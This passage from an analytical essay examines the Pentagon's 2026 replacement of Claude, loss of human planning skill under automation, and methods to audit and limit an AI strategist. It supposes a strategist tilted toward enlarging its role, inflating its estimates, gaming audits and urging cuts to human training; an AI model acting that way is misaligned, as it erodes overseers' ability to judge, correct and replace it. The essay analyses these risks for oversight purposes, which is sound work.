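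By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved, that everything on Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him saying that the transition had "been great". He didn't say what he was counting, which could be systems, users or queries. The remaining 10 percent might include the hardest cases.

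On 5 October, just over seven months after the order and more than five weeks past the deadline, the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people told the BBC that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that staff had used it throughout the dispute. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's copy of the BBC report, also cites several sources who said Claude was embedded in Maven. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that Maven had moved off Claude months earlier. He may have meant Palantir's own software, with Claude remaining in tools connected to it, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

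Even the final position is slightly unclear. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered "Not for sort of war activities", nor for supply-chain work or the things Anthropic refuses to do (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His answer is narrower than the department's October statement. The legal fight also continues. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

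The United States replaced its main military language model during a war, in about half the time Saunders's estimate suggests. It is less clear how much the military lost in the switch, because nobody has published a comparison of its work before and after. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and that Grok was much faster than either. He was defending his own policy, just as the contractors who complained in March were defending tools they had already set up. The models also improved between March and September, so Michael and the contractors could both have been right when they spoke.

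One official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes at home with Claude what would take him four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's software, which didn't let him build agents or connect the AI to his inbox. He might have had much the same trouble with Claude on those systems, so the time difference may not reflect what the Pentagon gave up.

The delay is also relevant to the safeguards in Oberman's model. He worried that the people who have to enforce a limit on an adviser might rely on it themselves. Here the order came from the top, but the users had to carry it out, and some of them stalled, which slowed Claude's removal without Claude having to do anything.

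### Changing the supplier and still depending on AI

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI models, so its experience is evidence about *dependence on one supplier*, meaning what a state would lose by switching to the next-best AI. It is much weaker evidence about *dependence on AI*, meaning what the state would lose if its own people had to do the work.

The air-defence case shows how different dependence on a supplier and dependence on AI can be. After two years of plan C, the strategist stops 78 percent of raids, while human crews would stop only 65 percent. Suppose a rival company's AI would stop 76 percent once it was running, but the defence would stop only 70 percent during a seven-month changeover. (The figures for the rival are invented.) With ten raids a month, about six more raids than usual would get through during the changeover, and the interception rate would then stay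 two percentage points lower. Those losses are the city's dependence on its supplier. Its dependence on AI is the 13-point gap between the strategist and human crews, which would remain even if the city could switch immediately to an equally good rival.

Military Times reported that, after the order, some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with programs such as Microsoft Excel. People could evidently still do that job, though presumably more slowly. No similar report covers finding targets, where speed mattered most and the military was already using AI when the war began.

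Meanwhile, the Pentagon's use of AI kept growing. Michael said the department had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", and his remedy was to buy several. Another official told Vincent that he wouldn't see any member of his team whose work hadn't been through an AI at least once. This rule makes consulting an AI a condition of doing the job, whichever company supplies it, though it isn't quite reliance, since his staff could ignore what the AI told them.

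Having more suppliers could deepen the department's dependence on AI. When Claude was the only model on classified networks, the risk of an outage or a dispute with Anthropic was a reason to keep people who could do the work. With several approved models, the department can expect at least one to be running, so it has less reason to pay for human planners as a reserve. If it kept fewer planners and all the models then failed together, perhaps because an enemy cut the networks they share, the loss would be greater than before.

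Replacing a superhuman strategist might also be much harder than replacing Claude. Michael observed that the leading model changes every month, or maybe every week, and the Pentagon could choose among rivals of roughly similar ability. If one company's strategist were far ahead of the rest, switching could mean accepting worse plans for years. Two strategies for a war are also almost impossible to compare, because a state can try only one of them, while users can fairly easily compare two models on the same satellite image.

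### Did Claude's advice make it harder to remove?

None of the published accounts describes Claude recommending a larger role for itself or arguing against its replacement, though it isn't clear that anyone has looked. They point to ordinary causes of the dependence: Claude reached classified networks first, many users thought it was the best model available, and software built around it took time to change. The case shows at most that adopting an AI adviser can raise dependence on its supplier. It is not evidence that training or procurement favoured self-entrenching advice, or that Claude aimed to entrench itself.

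Two people told Military Times that Maven used prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code. Ordinary code runs just as well after the model that wrote it is replaced, but engineers may have to rewrite and retest prompts when they switch to a different model. Claude may therefore have helped write some of the material that made it harder to replace. This could easily happen by accident, since anyone who builds a system around Claude will test it with Claude.

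The Pentagon could test whether Claude's design choices also contributed to the trouble in 2026. It has the old workflows and several models that can now write new ones. Engineers could give each model the same set of tasks, then measure how many hours it takes to move the resulting workflows to a rival model. If Claude's took 30 hours and the others took 10, that would be a reason to look for bias in its design choices. If they all took about 10, the trouble probably came from having built everything around one model.

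## The loss of human planning capacity

After the order to remove Claude, some Pentagon staff went back to searching datasets by hand. They could do this because they still had their jobs and presumably remembered how people did the work before AI. A state that had used an AI strategist for twenty years might have neither advantage. It would then have lost much of its *planning capacity*, meaning the people, skills, data and routines it needs to make and judge plans without the strategist. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this kind of loss enfeeblement and classes it among the risks that don't require any AI system to behave badly.

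Oberman's model leaves out the loss of human planning capacity, and the air-defence case assumes that it happens. Researchers have measured losses of skill among doctors, pilots and students. None of these studies tested military planners, so they can only suggest what would happen to a general staff.

### What a staff would lose

Planners learn mostly by planning. A junior officer drafts the fuel section of a plan, a senior one finds a mistake in it, and after some years the junior officer can find such mistakes in other people's drafts. If the AI strategist writes the drafts, junior officers lose this training, even if the ministry keeps every post filled.

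Staff colleges, where mid-career officers learn to plan large operations, would decline later than the staffs themselves. Their instructors learned the work on real staffs and can go on teaching it for years after those staffs stop doing it. But their successors will have spent their careers supervising a strategist, and will presumably teach that instead. Exercises maintain only the skills that officers use in them, so officers who run a war game with the strategist switched on practise reading its recommendations rather than planning.

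A staff also needs data that people can read. At Nellis, the vendor had to convert the data for its system. A ministry that planned with AI every day would eventually record everything directly in the machine's format and stop paying people to write summaries. Even skilled human planners who had to take over would then find little they could use.

### Why judging may depend on planning

Leaders also need officers who can judge a plan they didn't write. This ability may be hard to separate from the ability to write plans, so a state that lets its planners go may lose both.

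For *Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz interviewed six pilots about how they plan a flight. They liked having software calculate fuel and headings exactly, but they thought it vital to learn the sums by hand first, because this gives a pilot a rough idea of what the answer should be and a chance to notice when a figure looks wrong. A pilot without that experience may accept a dangerously low fuel estimate after somebody types in the wrong distance.

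People can often judge work they couldn't do themselves once they see the result, as a diner who can't cook can tell by tasting that a meal is bad. Leaders have to judge a war plan before anyone has tried it, so they need advisers who can imagine how it might go wrong, which is a large part of what planners do.

When two plans are nearly tied, leaders also need the second plan in order to judge the first. They can't learn that plan C (the strategist allocates the interceptors) is two points worse than plan A (human staff run the defence) unless somebody works out plan A in detail and estimates its results. If only the strategist can do that, the leaders are in the same position as the Kaiser in 1914, who had one up-to-date plan and nothing to compare it with.

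This argument is weaker for a superhuman strategist, whose best plans might look wrong even to excellent human planners. Those planners would judge its plans poorly even at full skill, so getting out of practice would do less harm to their ability to judge them. Their skills would still be useful if the strategist became unavailable and they had to run a plan of their own, even a worse one.

### Pilots who stop navigating

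Volz also ran an experiment on planning skills. Students who had never planned a flight learned to calculate headings, speeds, distances and fuel with a circular slide rule, and practised until they got every question right. They then came back for five sessions, two weeks apart. Everyone used the slide rule in the first and last sessions. In the three between, one group kept using it, another used an automatic version, and a third alternated. The 46 students who finished got these shares of the questions right:

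| Tool used in the middle sessions | First session | Last session |
|---|---|---|
| Slide rule | 70% | 50% |
| Alternating | 83% | 47% |
| Automatic version | 77% | 37% |

The students with the automatic version lost 40 points and those with the slide rule lost 20, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The slide-rule group's scores fell between the first two sessions and then held steady, so practice preserved their skill without improving it, possibly because nobody told them which answers were wrong. The automatic version seems to have done harm just by replacing practice. The longer a group went without the slide rule, the more its score had dropped when it used one again. These students were beginners, though, and experts may forget more slowly.

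In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator with various kinds of automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot how to steer switched off. They had much more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was. Without the navigation computer, seven of the 16 missed the point at which they should have broken off the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the flight without a navigation error.

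Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots faulty instruments and disabled the warnings. When one heading indicator malfunctioned, 15 of the 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 10 checked the other instruments and 9 worked out the problem. Pilots who had practised puzzling failures in their airline's training did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures. An officer might similarly sense that something is wrong with an AI strategist's plan but be unable to say what, and such a vague objection would persuade few ministers.

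Because the researchers tested each pilot once and had no comparison group, they couldn't measure how much skill the pilots had lost, or show that automation was the cause. But their results match those of a 1971 experiment in which trained pilots stopped flying for four months. Those pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill, but became significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of a flight. Military planning consists almost entirely of this kind of thinking, so planning skill may also fade quickly.

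Watching the automation closely might slow the loss. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). But this could also mean that attentive people are better pilots, with or without automation.

### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The most direct measurement of skill loss under AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the date of an examination determined whether it was used. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients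 (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of patients examined without the AI (145 of 648). The confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

All four centres adopted the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could also have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment couldn't rule out every such difference. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that the AI alone was responsible.

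With the AI switched on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent without it a few months earlier. The drop could be due to chance or to a busy winter that lowered detection across the board, or the AI may have made up for only about half of the skill it had eroded. Budzyń and colleagues point out that, if the AI did erode skill, a trial begun after it arrived would compare 25.3 percent with the doctors' new unaided rate of 22.4 percent. The trial would find a gain of about three points, although both figures are below the original rate. An auditor who compared an AI strategist with a staff that had stopped practising could make the same mistake.

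*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A later trial in Norway found no significant loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before, 26.7 percent with the AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. Of all 13 doctors, six did worse afterwards than before, five did better and two stayed the same. The margin of error for the experienced group still allows for a fall of about five percentage points.

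The AI also didn't help Norway's experienced doctors while they had it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked using it. People who don't rely on a tool are unlikely to lose skill because of it. Leaders would rely heavily on a strategist that won battles, so the Norwegian result may understate the risk to human planning skill.

Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference between the two studies. The Polish doctors worked without the AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up, so the loss might fade once the tool is gone. If so, which study is the better guide for a state depends on how the state loses its strategist. Planners whose strategist fails during a raid are like the Polish doctors, since they have to work alone after relying on it the day before. If the government instead retires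 the strategist in peacetime, its planners would have time to recover, as the Norwegian doctors may have done.

### Students and language models

Most experiments with language models test people much sooner, often within the same session. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises several. High-school students who could use an AI freely did better on mathematics practice problems, but worse than a control group when they later worked alone. A version designed to tutor them avoided most of the harm. In another experiment, programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar set of coding tools. In a third, AI helped people while they had it but had no detectable effect on their skill afterwards. According to the paper, such results don't by themselves establish lasting loss.

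In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had solved 12 problems with AI help did worse than a control group once the help ended, and gave up more often. The gap may be exaggerated, because the researchers excluded people who couldn't solve basic fraction problems, but some of those people in the AI group might have passed by asking the AI. The higher rate of giving up is the more worrying result for military staff, who would have to plan without AI in an emergency.

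*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real, discussed them with an AI, and then judged new items alone. The AI raised accuracy by 21 percent during the discussions, but by the fourth week accuracy on the new items was 15.3 percent lower than at the start. Accuracy before each discussion didn't change significantly, so people may have kept their skill but made less effort just after an AI had been doing the work. A minister's advisers would be in that state most of the time if they consulted the strategist all day.

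How people use the AI also seems to matter. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it. But their later skill was more closely related to how much they still reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked for help. If the same is true of planners, officers who draft a plan and then compare it with the AI's might keep much of their skill, while those who only approve its plans would lose it, even if both groups consulted the AI equally often.

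### Two hundred planners

Skills can fade while the staff stays the same size, but a ministry with an excellent strategist would also be tempted to employ fewer planners. Suppose it has 200, a fifth leave each year, and 40 recruits replace them. It now cuts the intake to 10 and dismisses nobody. (All these figures are invented.) Each year it keeps 80 percent of its planners and adds 10, so after *t* years it has

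$$N_t = 50 + 150 \times 0.8^t$$

About 127 people remain after three years and 99 after five. The number keeps falling toward 50, where 10 people leave and 10 join each year.

Suppose the ministry restores the intake to 40 after the fifth year. The remaining gap then shrinks by only a fifth each year. Experience returns even more slowly, as the last column shows.

| Year | Planners | Planners with at least five years' service |
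|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 66 |
| 3 | 127 | 66 |
| 5 (intake restored) | 99 | 66 |
| 7 | 135 | 48 |
| 10 | 167 | 32 |
| 15 | 189 | 55 |
| 20 | 196 | 62 |

The hiring cut has no effect on the number of experienced planners for the first five years, because the people the ministry didn't hire would still have been newcomers. A minister who checked in year 5 would find no loss of experienced staff. The number of experienced planners then halves, reaching its lowest point in year 10, five years after the ministry corrected its mistake. By then the total number of planners has mostly recovered and the problem appears to be over.

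Even these figures overstate how much planning experience would remain, because they include years spent supervising an AI strategist. They are also based on a constant rate of departure, but ambitious officers might leave sooner if the strategist did the interesting work.

To recover faster and get back to 200 planners in a single year, the ministry would need about 121 recruits, three times the old intake, and would have about 56 veterans to train them. A staff college that had shrunk to teach 10 people a year would have to teach twelve times as many. Recalling retired planners would help if the ministry did it while they still remembered the work.

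### Which skills may safely lapse

A state shouldn't try to keep every skill it has. Over five years, the smaller intake frees roughly 350 years of officers' work, and some of those people would do more good elsewhere. Officers can also use computers and still plan for themselves without the strategist, for example by calculating fuel loads in an ordinary spreadsheet.

A state might reasonably let a skill lapse if people could relearn it in the time they would have, and if no other skill the state needs depends on it. Drawing up a timetable for trucks probably passes the first test, since an officer could presumably relearn it in weeks. It may fail the second if officers learn to notice an impossible timetable by drawing up timetables by hand, which is what Volz's pilots believed about their own sums. Deciding which of two cities to defend fails the first test, because nobody can acquire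 that judgement during a crisis.

The strategist would probably advise on which skills to drop, since staffing is part of planning. A strategist biased toward deepening the state's dependence on it could recommend ending the training courses that best prepare people to manage without it, and each cut would save real money.

AI could also make human planners better. Exercises are expensive partly because they need many people to play the enemy, and an AI strategist could play that role every day for every officer at the staff college. Some evidence from medicine is encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six endoscopists retrospectively in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better on measures of quality. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study in which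 doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, and the best doctors kept improving. A published comment on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a reassuring signal. But the doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. In Pedersen and colleagues' own study, beginners found more polyps with the AI, but showed no significant lasting gain after adjustment for differences between patients.

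I think the case for using AI as a teacher is fairly strong, because the harm in these studies seems to come from AI doing people's work for them, and a tutor can hold back the answer. Endoscopists can check what the AI taught them against a biopsy, but planners have no such direct check. Officers who learned about war from the strategist might come to share its assumptions, including any bias toward plans that enlarge its role. They could then still plan, but would judge its advice less independently. A ministry could reduce this risk by training its officers with a different vendor's system, although both systems might be biased toward AI.

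### When the loss matters

The loss of planning capacity would do no harm if the strategist never failed, nobody attacked it and the leaders never wanted to overrule it.

A short failure of the AI strategist might do little harm, because a staff can follow its last plan for a few days. A longer one, such as a loss of service during a dispute with the vendor, would leave the staff carrying out a plan that no longer fitted the war. Using several independent suppliers would protect the state against most failures of this kind.

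An attack on the strategist is worse than an accidental failure because the enemy chooses when it happens. The loss of planning capacity also makes an attack more worthwhile. In the air-defence case, an enemy would have gained nothing by disabling the strategist at the start, but two years later, with the city's crews out of practice, it would get 13 more raids in every hundred through. The strategist would by then be one of the best targets in the country.

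Leaders need officers who can tell them when to overrule the strategist. Suppose, again with invented rates, that one plan in ten is seriously flawed. Skilled officers object to 60 percent of the flawed plans and 5 percent of the sound ones, so about 57 percent of their objections are correct. Out-of-practice officers object to 30 percent of the flawed plans and 15 percent of the sound ones, so only about 18 percent of their objections are correct. Leaders who noticed this would be right to start ignoring their officers. They would keep the formal power to reject any plan but would have no good way to decide which ones to reject, and the officers would have even less reason to practise finding flaws.

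## How a tilt could be detected and dependence limited

Officers who have lost the skill to find flaws in a plan can't do much to help leaders who suspect that the strategist is favouring its own role. The leaders would need evidence that doesn't depend on that skill. They could examine how the strategist's plans turned out or which plans it chose. When the available plans are nearly tied, leaders would learn far more from its choices than from the outcomes.

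### Why results reveal so little

Suppose the ministry in the air-defence case could try out both plan A (human staff run the defence), which stops 80 percent of raids, and plan C (the strategist allocates the interceptors), which stops 78 percent. The number of raids it would need under each plan to tell them apart is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

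Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.80 and 0.78, *n* is about 6,500 raids under each plan, which would take 108 years at ten raids a month in total. A one-point difference would require nearly four times as many raids.

A simulator could run 13,000 raids in an afternoon, but its errors could easily exceed two points, and the ministry may have bought it from the strategist's vendor.

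### Counting choices

A tilt that barely affects results can still produce a very lopsided set of recommendations. Suppose an auditor collects 24 decisions in which two plans were nearly tied and only one of them enlarged the strategist's role. A strategist with no tilt should favour the larger role about half the time. If it did so in 18 of the 24, the probability of a count at least that high by luck is

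$$\sum_{k=18}^{24}\binom{24}{k}\frac{1}{2^{24}} = \frac{190{,}051}{16{,}777{,}216} \approx 0.011$$

or about 1 in 90. A busy ministry might make 24 such decisions in a few months.

The chance that the strategist is untilted also depends on how suspicious the leaders were to begin with, so it isn't simply 1 in 90. Suppose they first thought there was a 10 percent chance the strategist was tilted, and that a tilted strategist would pick the larger role 75 percent of the time. Such a strategist is about 23 times as likely as an untilted one to pick it exactly 18 times out of 24, so their suspicion should rise to about 72 percent.

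A count this small would usually miss a mild tilt. An auditor who raised the alarm at 17 or more would catch a strategist that favours itself 75 percent of the time in about three out of four audits, but would catch one that does so 60 percent of the time in only about one in five. Catching the milder tilt reliably would take roughly 150 decisions.

### What a fair count requires

Someone other than the strategist has to estimate how well each plan would work. If the strategist adds three points to the score of its own plan, C, that plan appears to beat A by 81 to 80 and the recommendation looks justified. The estimators should also decide which plans are nearly tied, and which enlarge the strategist's role, before they learn what it recommended. Otherwise they may look for ties only where they already suspect a tilt.

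A superhuman strategist makes a tilt harder to detect, because it might recommend plan C for real advantages that the estimators miss. The auditor could then adapt the experiment proposed earlier for language models by resubmitting the same decisions with a human staff or another vendor's system in the larger role.

The auditor also needs a fair estimate of how often an honest strategist would choose the plan that gives it the larger role, and half is only a starting assumption. An honest strategist might favour live data feeds because they improve next year's plans. If it would choose the larger role 60 percent of the time, a count of 18 or more would happen by chance in about one audit in ten, and the leaders' suspicion should rise from 10 percent to only about 27 percent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds a similar problem in research on whether AI models agree with one another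 too often, where changing the assumed baseline can drastically change the conclusion. A ministry could estimate its own baseline by giving the same pairs of plans to retired officers who gain nothing from either, and it should fix the figure before counting.

The third requirement is that someone other than the strategist drafts at least one serious alternative, if only for a random sample of decisions. If the strategist writes all the options and never drafts plan A, there is no near tie to count, and the leaders are choosing among plans that all enlarge its role.

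Even then, the decisions may not be independent. Once the ministry has connected the radar feeds, several later plans may use them by default. If the 24 decisions amount to eight separate ones, with six favouring the strategist, chance alone would produce six or more about one time in seven. A strategist that knew about the count could also choose evenly in small decisions and favour itself in large ones, so the auditor should examine the largest decisions separately.

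Even a clear tilt would not show whether the strategist is aiming for a larger role. The leaders could act without knowing this, because choosing A when the options are nearly tied would lose them little, whatever caused the tilt.

### Pricing and rationing a larger role

A state can also limit its dependence without first finding a tilt. Nobody has tested the following measures on an AI strategist, so the evidence for them comes from companies, current language models and Pentagon policy.

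| Measure | What it limits | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated dependence cost for every plan | Dependence that nobody notices | Staff time | Officials guess low to get plans approved |
| A fixed limit on new roles | How fast the role grows | Some good plans have to wait | Existing roles expand |
| A separate body that decides on access | Access | Delay | Its members rely on the strategist's reasons |
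| A second planner | One-sided options and estimates | A second staff or system | It shares the tilt |
| Exercises without the strategist | Loss of skill | Time away from other training | Drills become predictable |
| Limits on memory and tenure | The gain from cultivating reliance | Lost knowledge | Leaders keep granting extensions |
| Portable data and interfaces | Dependence on one supplier | Harder integration | The state still can't do without AI |

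The dependence cost of a plan is an estimate of what the state would lose if the strategist failed after, say, two years of following it. Suppose plan C really would stop 81 percent of raids, against 80 for plan A, but under C the human crews would get so little practice that they would stop only 65 percent without the strategist. C is then better only if the state expects to be without its strategist for less than about 6 percent of raids. Leaders who saw only the 81 and 80 percent figures would not think to ask how often the strategist might be unavailable.

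Shleifer and Vishny argue that a rational budgeting system should allow for managers' incentive to invest in projects that entrench them. Where owners can't judge strategy accurately, they expect firms to use simple rules, such as fixed capital limits for divisions. A division with a fixed budget has to give up some entrenching projects without head office having to identify them. Its managers also have less reason to lobby for each project and distort the figures. Because investment is slower, head office can see how a manager performs before giving them more money.

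A ministry could similarly limit the strategist to three new standing roles a year. This would stop good projects along with bad ones, as Shleifer and Vishny concede such limits do in companies. They infer that the limits are useful from the fact that firms adopt them, but adoption is weak evidence that the limits prevent entrenchment.

Companies also require new projects to return more than the cost of the money invested in them. A ministry could similarly adopt a plan that enlarges the strategist's role only if it beat the best alternative by, say, three points. Suppose six of ten such plans would improve results by two points each and four would worsen them by two. The rule would block all ten, giving up 12 points of improvement to avoid 8 points of harm. It is worthwhile only if the dependence it prevents matters more than the net loss of 4 points. The strategist could get past this rule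 by inflating its estimates. Inflated estimates wouldn't get it past a limit of three roles a year, but it might ask for broader roles, such as "manage air defence" instead of "allocate interceptors", that still counted as one each.

The strategist's access to data needs a separate decision because the people responsible for next week's defence will nearly always want it to have more. A body without that responsibility could grant access for a fixed period and require a new justification for each renewal. McNamara set a loose precedent when he took over the job of stating how many nuclear weapons the United States needed.

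The United States is moving the other way. In a January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) gave its AI office authority to direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who denies the office's request has seven days to justify the refusal to a senior official. The memo also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. These rules probably remove a lot of pointless obstruction, but they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit access. A separate body would also struggle if its members had to ask the strategist whether the strategist's own requests were reasonable.

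### A second planner

A second planner could draft the missing alternative, check the strategist's estimates and give the leaders someone else to consult when they doubt its advice. Another company's AI would be cheapest, but it may share the strategist's errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time, though that baseline is probably too low because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. By the time a state could buy two superhuman strategists, they might make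 very similar errors.

Models from different companies also tend to make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 questions whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three equally accurate, unbiased forecasts whose errors correlate at ρ multiplies the mean squared error of a single forecast by (1 + 2ρ)/3. This reduces the error by more than half at a correlation of 0.2, but by only about 15 percent at 0.77.

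The contrast with people may be exaggerated. When an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction, so some correlation would appear even among forecasters who had nothing in common. The human range also comes from other research, not from the same 568 questions, and these models are now old.

Models also seem to share preferences about strategy. Fortune (2026) describes a study that gave seven leading models business dilemmas, such as whether to favour long-term or short-term growth, in 15,000 simulations. According to NYU Stern (2026), where one of the researchers teaches, the models almost uniformly chose the same fashionable strategies whatever the context. *Pro-AI Bias* found that all 11 models it tested overestimated AI salaries. Together, these findings make it quite plausible that two AI planners would share a tilt toward AI.

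An AI that reviews plans instead of writing them can also misjudge them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama had scored 51 percent and the small Qwen 41 on versions of the questions with a key. Kim and colleagues also found that markers underrate models more accurate than themselves, because they mark right answers as wrong on questions they get wrong themselves. A weaker AI reviewing a superhuman strategist could therefore approve the errors they share and object to the strategist's best ideas.

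Human planners are biased too, since plan A keeps them employed. But their bias runs against the strategist's, much as the Navy's interests ran against the Air Force's in the 1950s, and a leader learns more from advisers who would exaggerate in opposite directions. Human planners are expensive, however, and a superhuman strategist's plan would be better than theirs nearly every time, so leaders might stop reading theirs. The planners would still be useful for supplying alternatives, and the work would keep them in practice.

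Leaders also have to be careful how they combine two sets of advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an adviser who knows that the decision maker may also consult an AI, and who shifts the recommendation to offset the AI's. Suppose a strategist wants control of 70 percent of the interceptors and expects the second planner to suggest 40. If the leaders always split the difference, the strategist can recommend 100 and get 70. If they instead chose one of the two proposals unchanged, the strategist would have less reason to exaggerate, because an extreme proposal would be more likely to be rejected.

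### Exercises without the strategist

Regular exercises with the strategist switched off would measure dependence directly and give the staff practice. They need far fewer cases than a comparison of near-tied plans because the difference being measured is much larger. In the air-defence case, the gap after two years was 78 percent against 65, and detecting it takes about 185 simulated raids for each figure. The results could also replace guesswork about the harm each plan would do by increasing dependence.

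Practice slowed the loss of skill among Volz's students, but training with rehearsed failures did little to help the pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested. A staff would learn very little from switching off the strategist on the first Monday of every quarter if it had read the strategist's plan the Friday before. The exercises should be unannounced, vary the problem and run long enough for the strategist's most recent plan to go out of date.

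Officers have other things to practise, and commanders may not welcome an exercise designed to show what their staff can't do without AI. American policy currently discourages such exercises too, because under the January memo any exercise that doesn't "meaningfully incorporate" AI faces a funding review. A staff could perhaps comply and still test itself by running each exercise twice, once with AI and once without.

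### Memory and tenure

In Oberman's model, resetting memory often enough removes the incentive to cultivate reliance. Experiments on current models have also found that stored notes about users can make a model too agreeable, which is a more ordinary reason to limit memory.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user express a misconception in one conversation and then asked the model a related question. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could read the whole earlier conversation, it abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one in 1.6 percent of cases. When it could read only the short notes that a commercial memory product had extracted, it did so in 40.2 percent. The notes tended to keep the user's mistake and drop the assistant's correction. The effect was much larger for moral questions than for scientific ones.

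*PersistBench* (2026) likewise found that switching off long-term memory substantially reduced undue agreement. But the size of the effect depends on the model. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), stored user profiles were associated with 16 to 45 percent more agreement in three models and no significant change in GPT 5.1.

A strategist with such notes might keep agreeing with a minister's old mistake about the enemy, which could earn the minister's trust for the wrong reasons. But wiping its memory would also remove what it had learned. Bensal and colleagues found that accurate stored notes led models to correct 72 to 87 percent of their initial errors on moral questions and about 40 percent on scientific ones. Letting the strategist read complete records owned by the state looks better than giving it a vendor's summaries or no memory. But this wouldn't remove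 the incentive in Oberman's model, which depends on how long the relationship lasts.

A fixed term addresses that more directly. Shleifer and Vishny suggest that a board can prevent many entrenching investments by protecting the chief executive from competition for the job or promising generous severance pay, because an executive who is safe for now has less reason to become irreplaceable. In the earlier tenure calculation, the strategist gained from the tilt because it doubled its expected time in post. With a fixed term of five years, whatever it recommended, it would score 0.80 × 5 = 4.0 without the tilt and 0.78 × 5 = 3.9 with it, so it would have no reason to favour plan C.

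A guaranteed term would also protect a bad strategist, so the state would need an exception for clear failure. The incentive to deepen dependence would return if the same vendor could supply the next strategist, because the old one could act in its successor's favor. Leaders would also be very tempted to extend the term during a war, when changing advisers is most dangerous. The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude also slipped.

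### Contracts that let the state leave

Contracts can require a vendor to hand over the state's data in a form others can use and to document how its system connects to other systems. The January memo requires this of programme managers, who must obtain interfaces and documentation good enough for an outside company to integrate its product without the main contractor's help. In a commentary for Federal News Network on the Pentagon's move to several suppliers, Roslyn Layton argues that being able to swap vendors gives the Pentagon bargaining power, but accepts that integration and coordination become harder.

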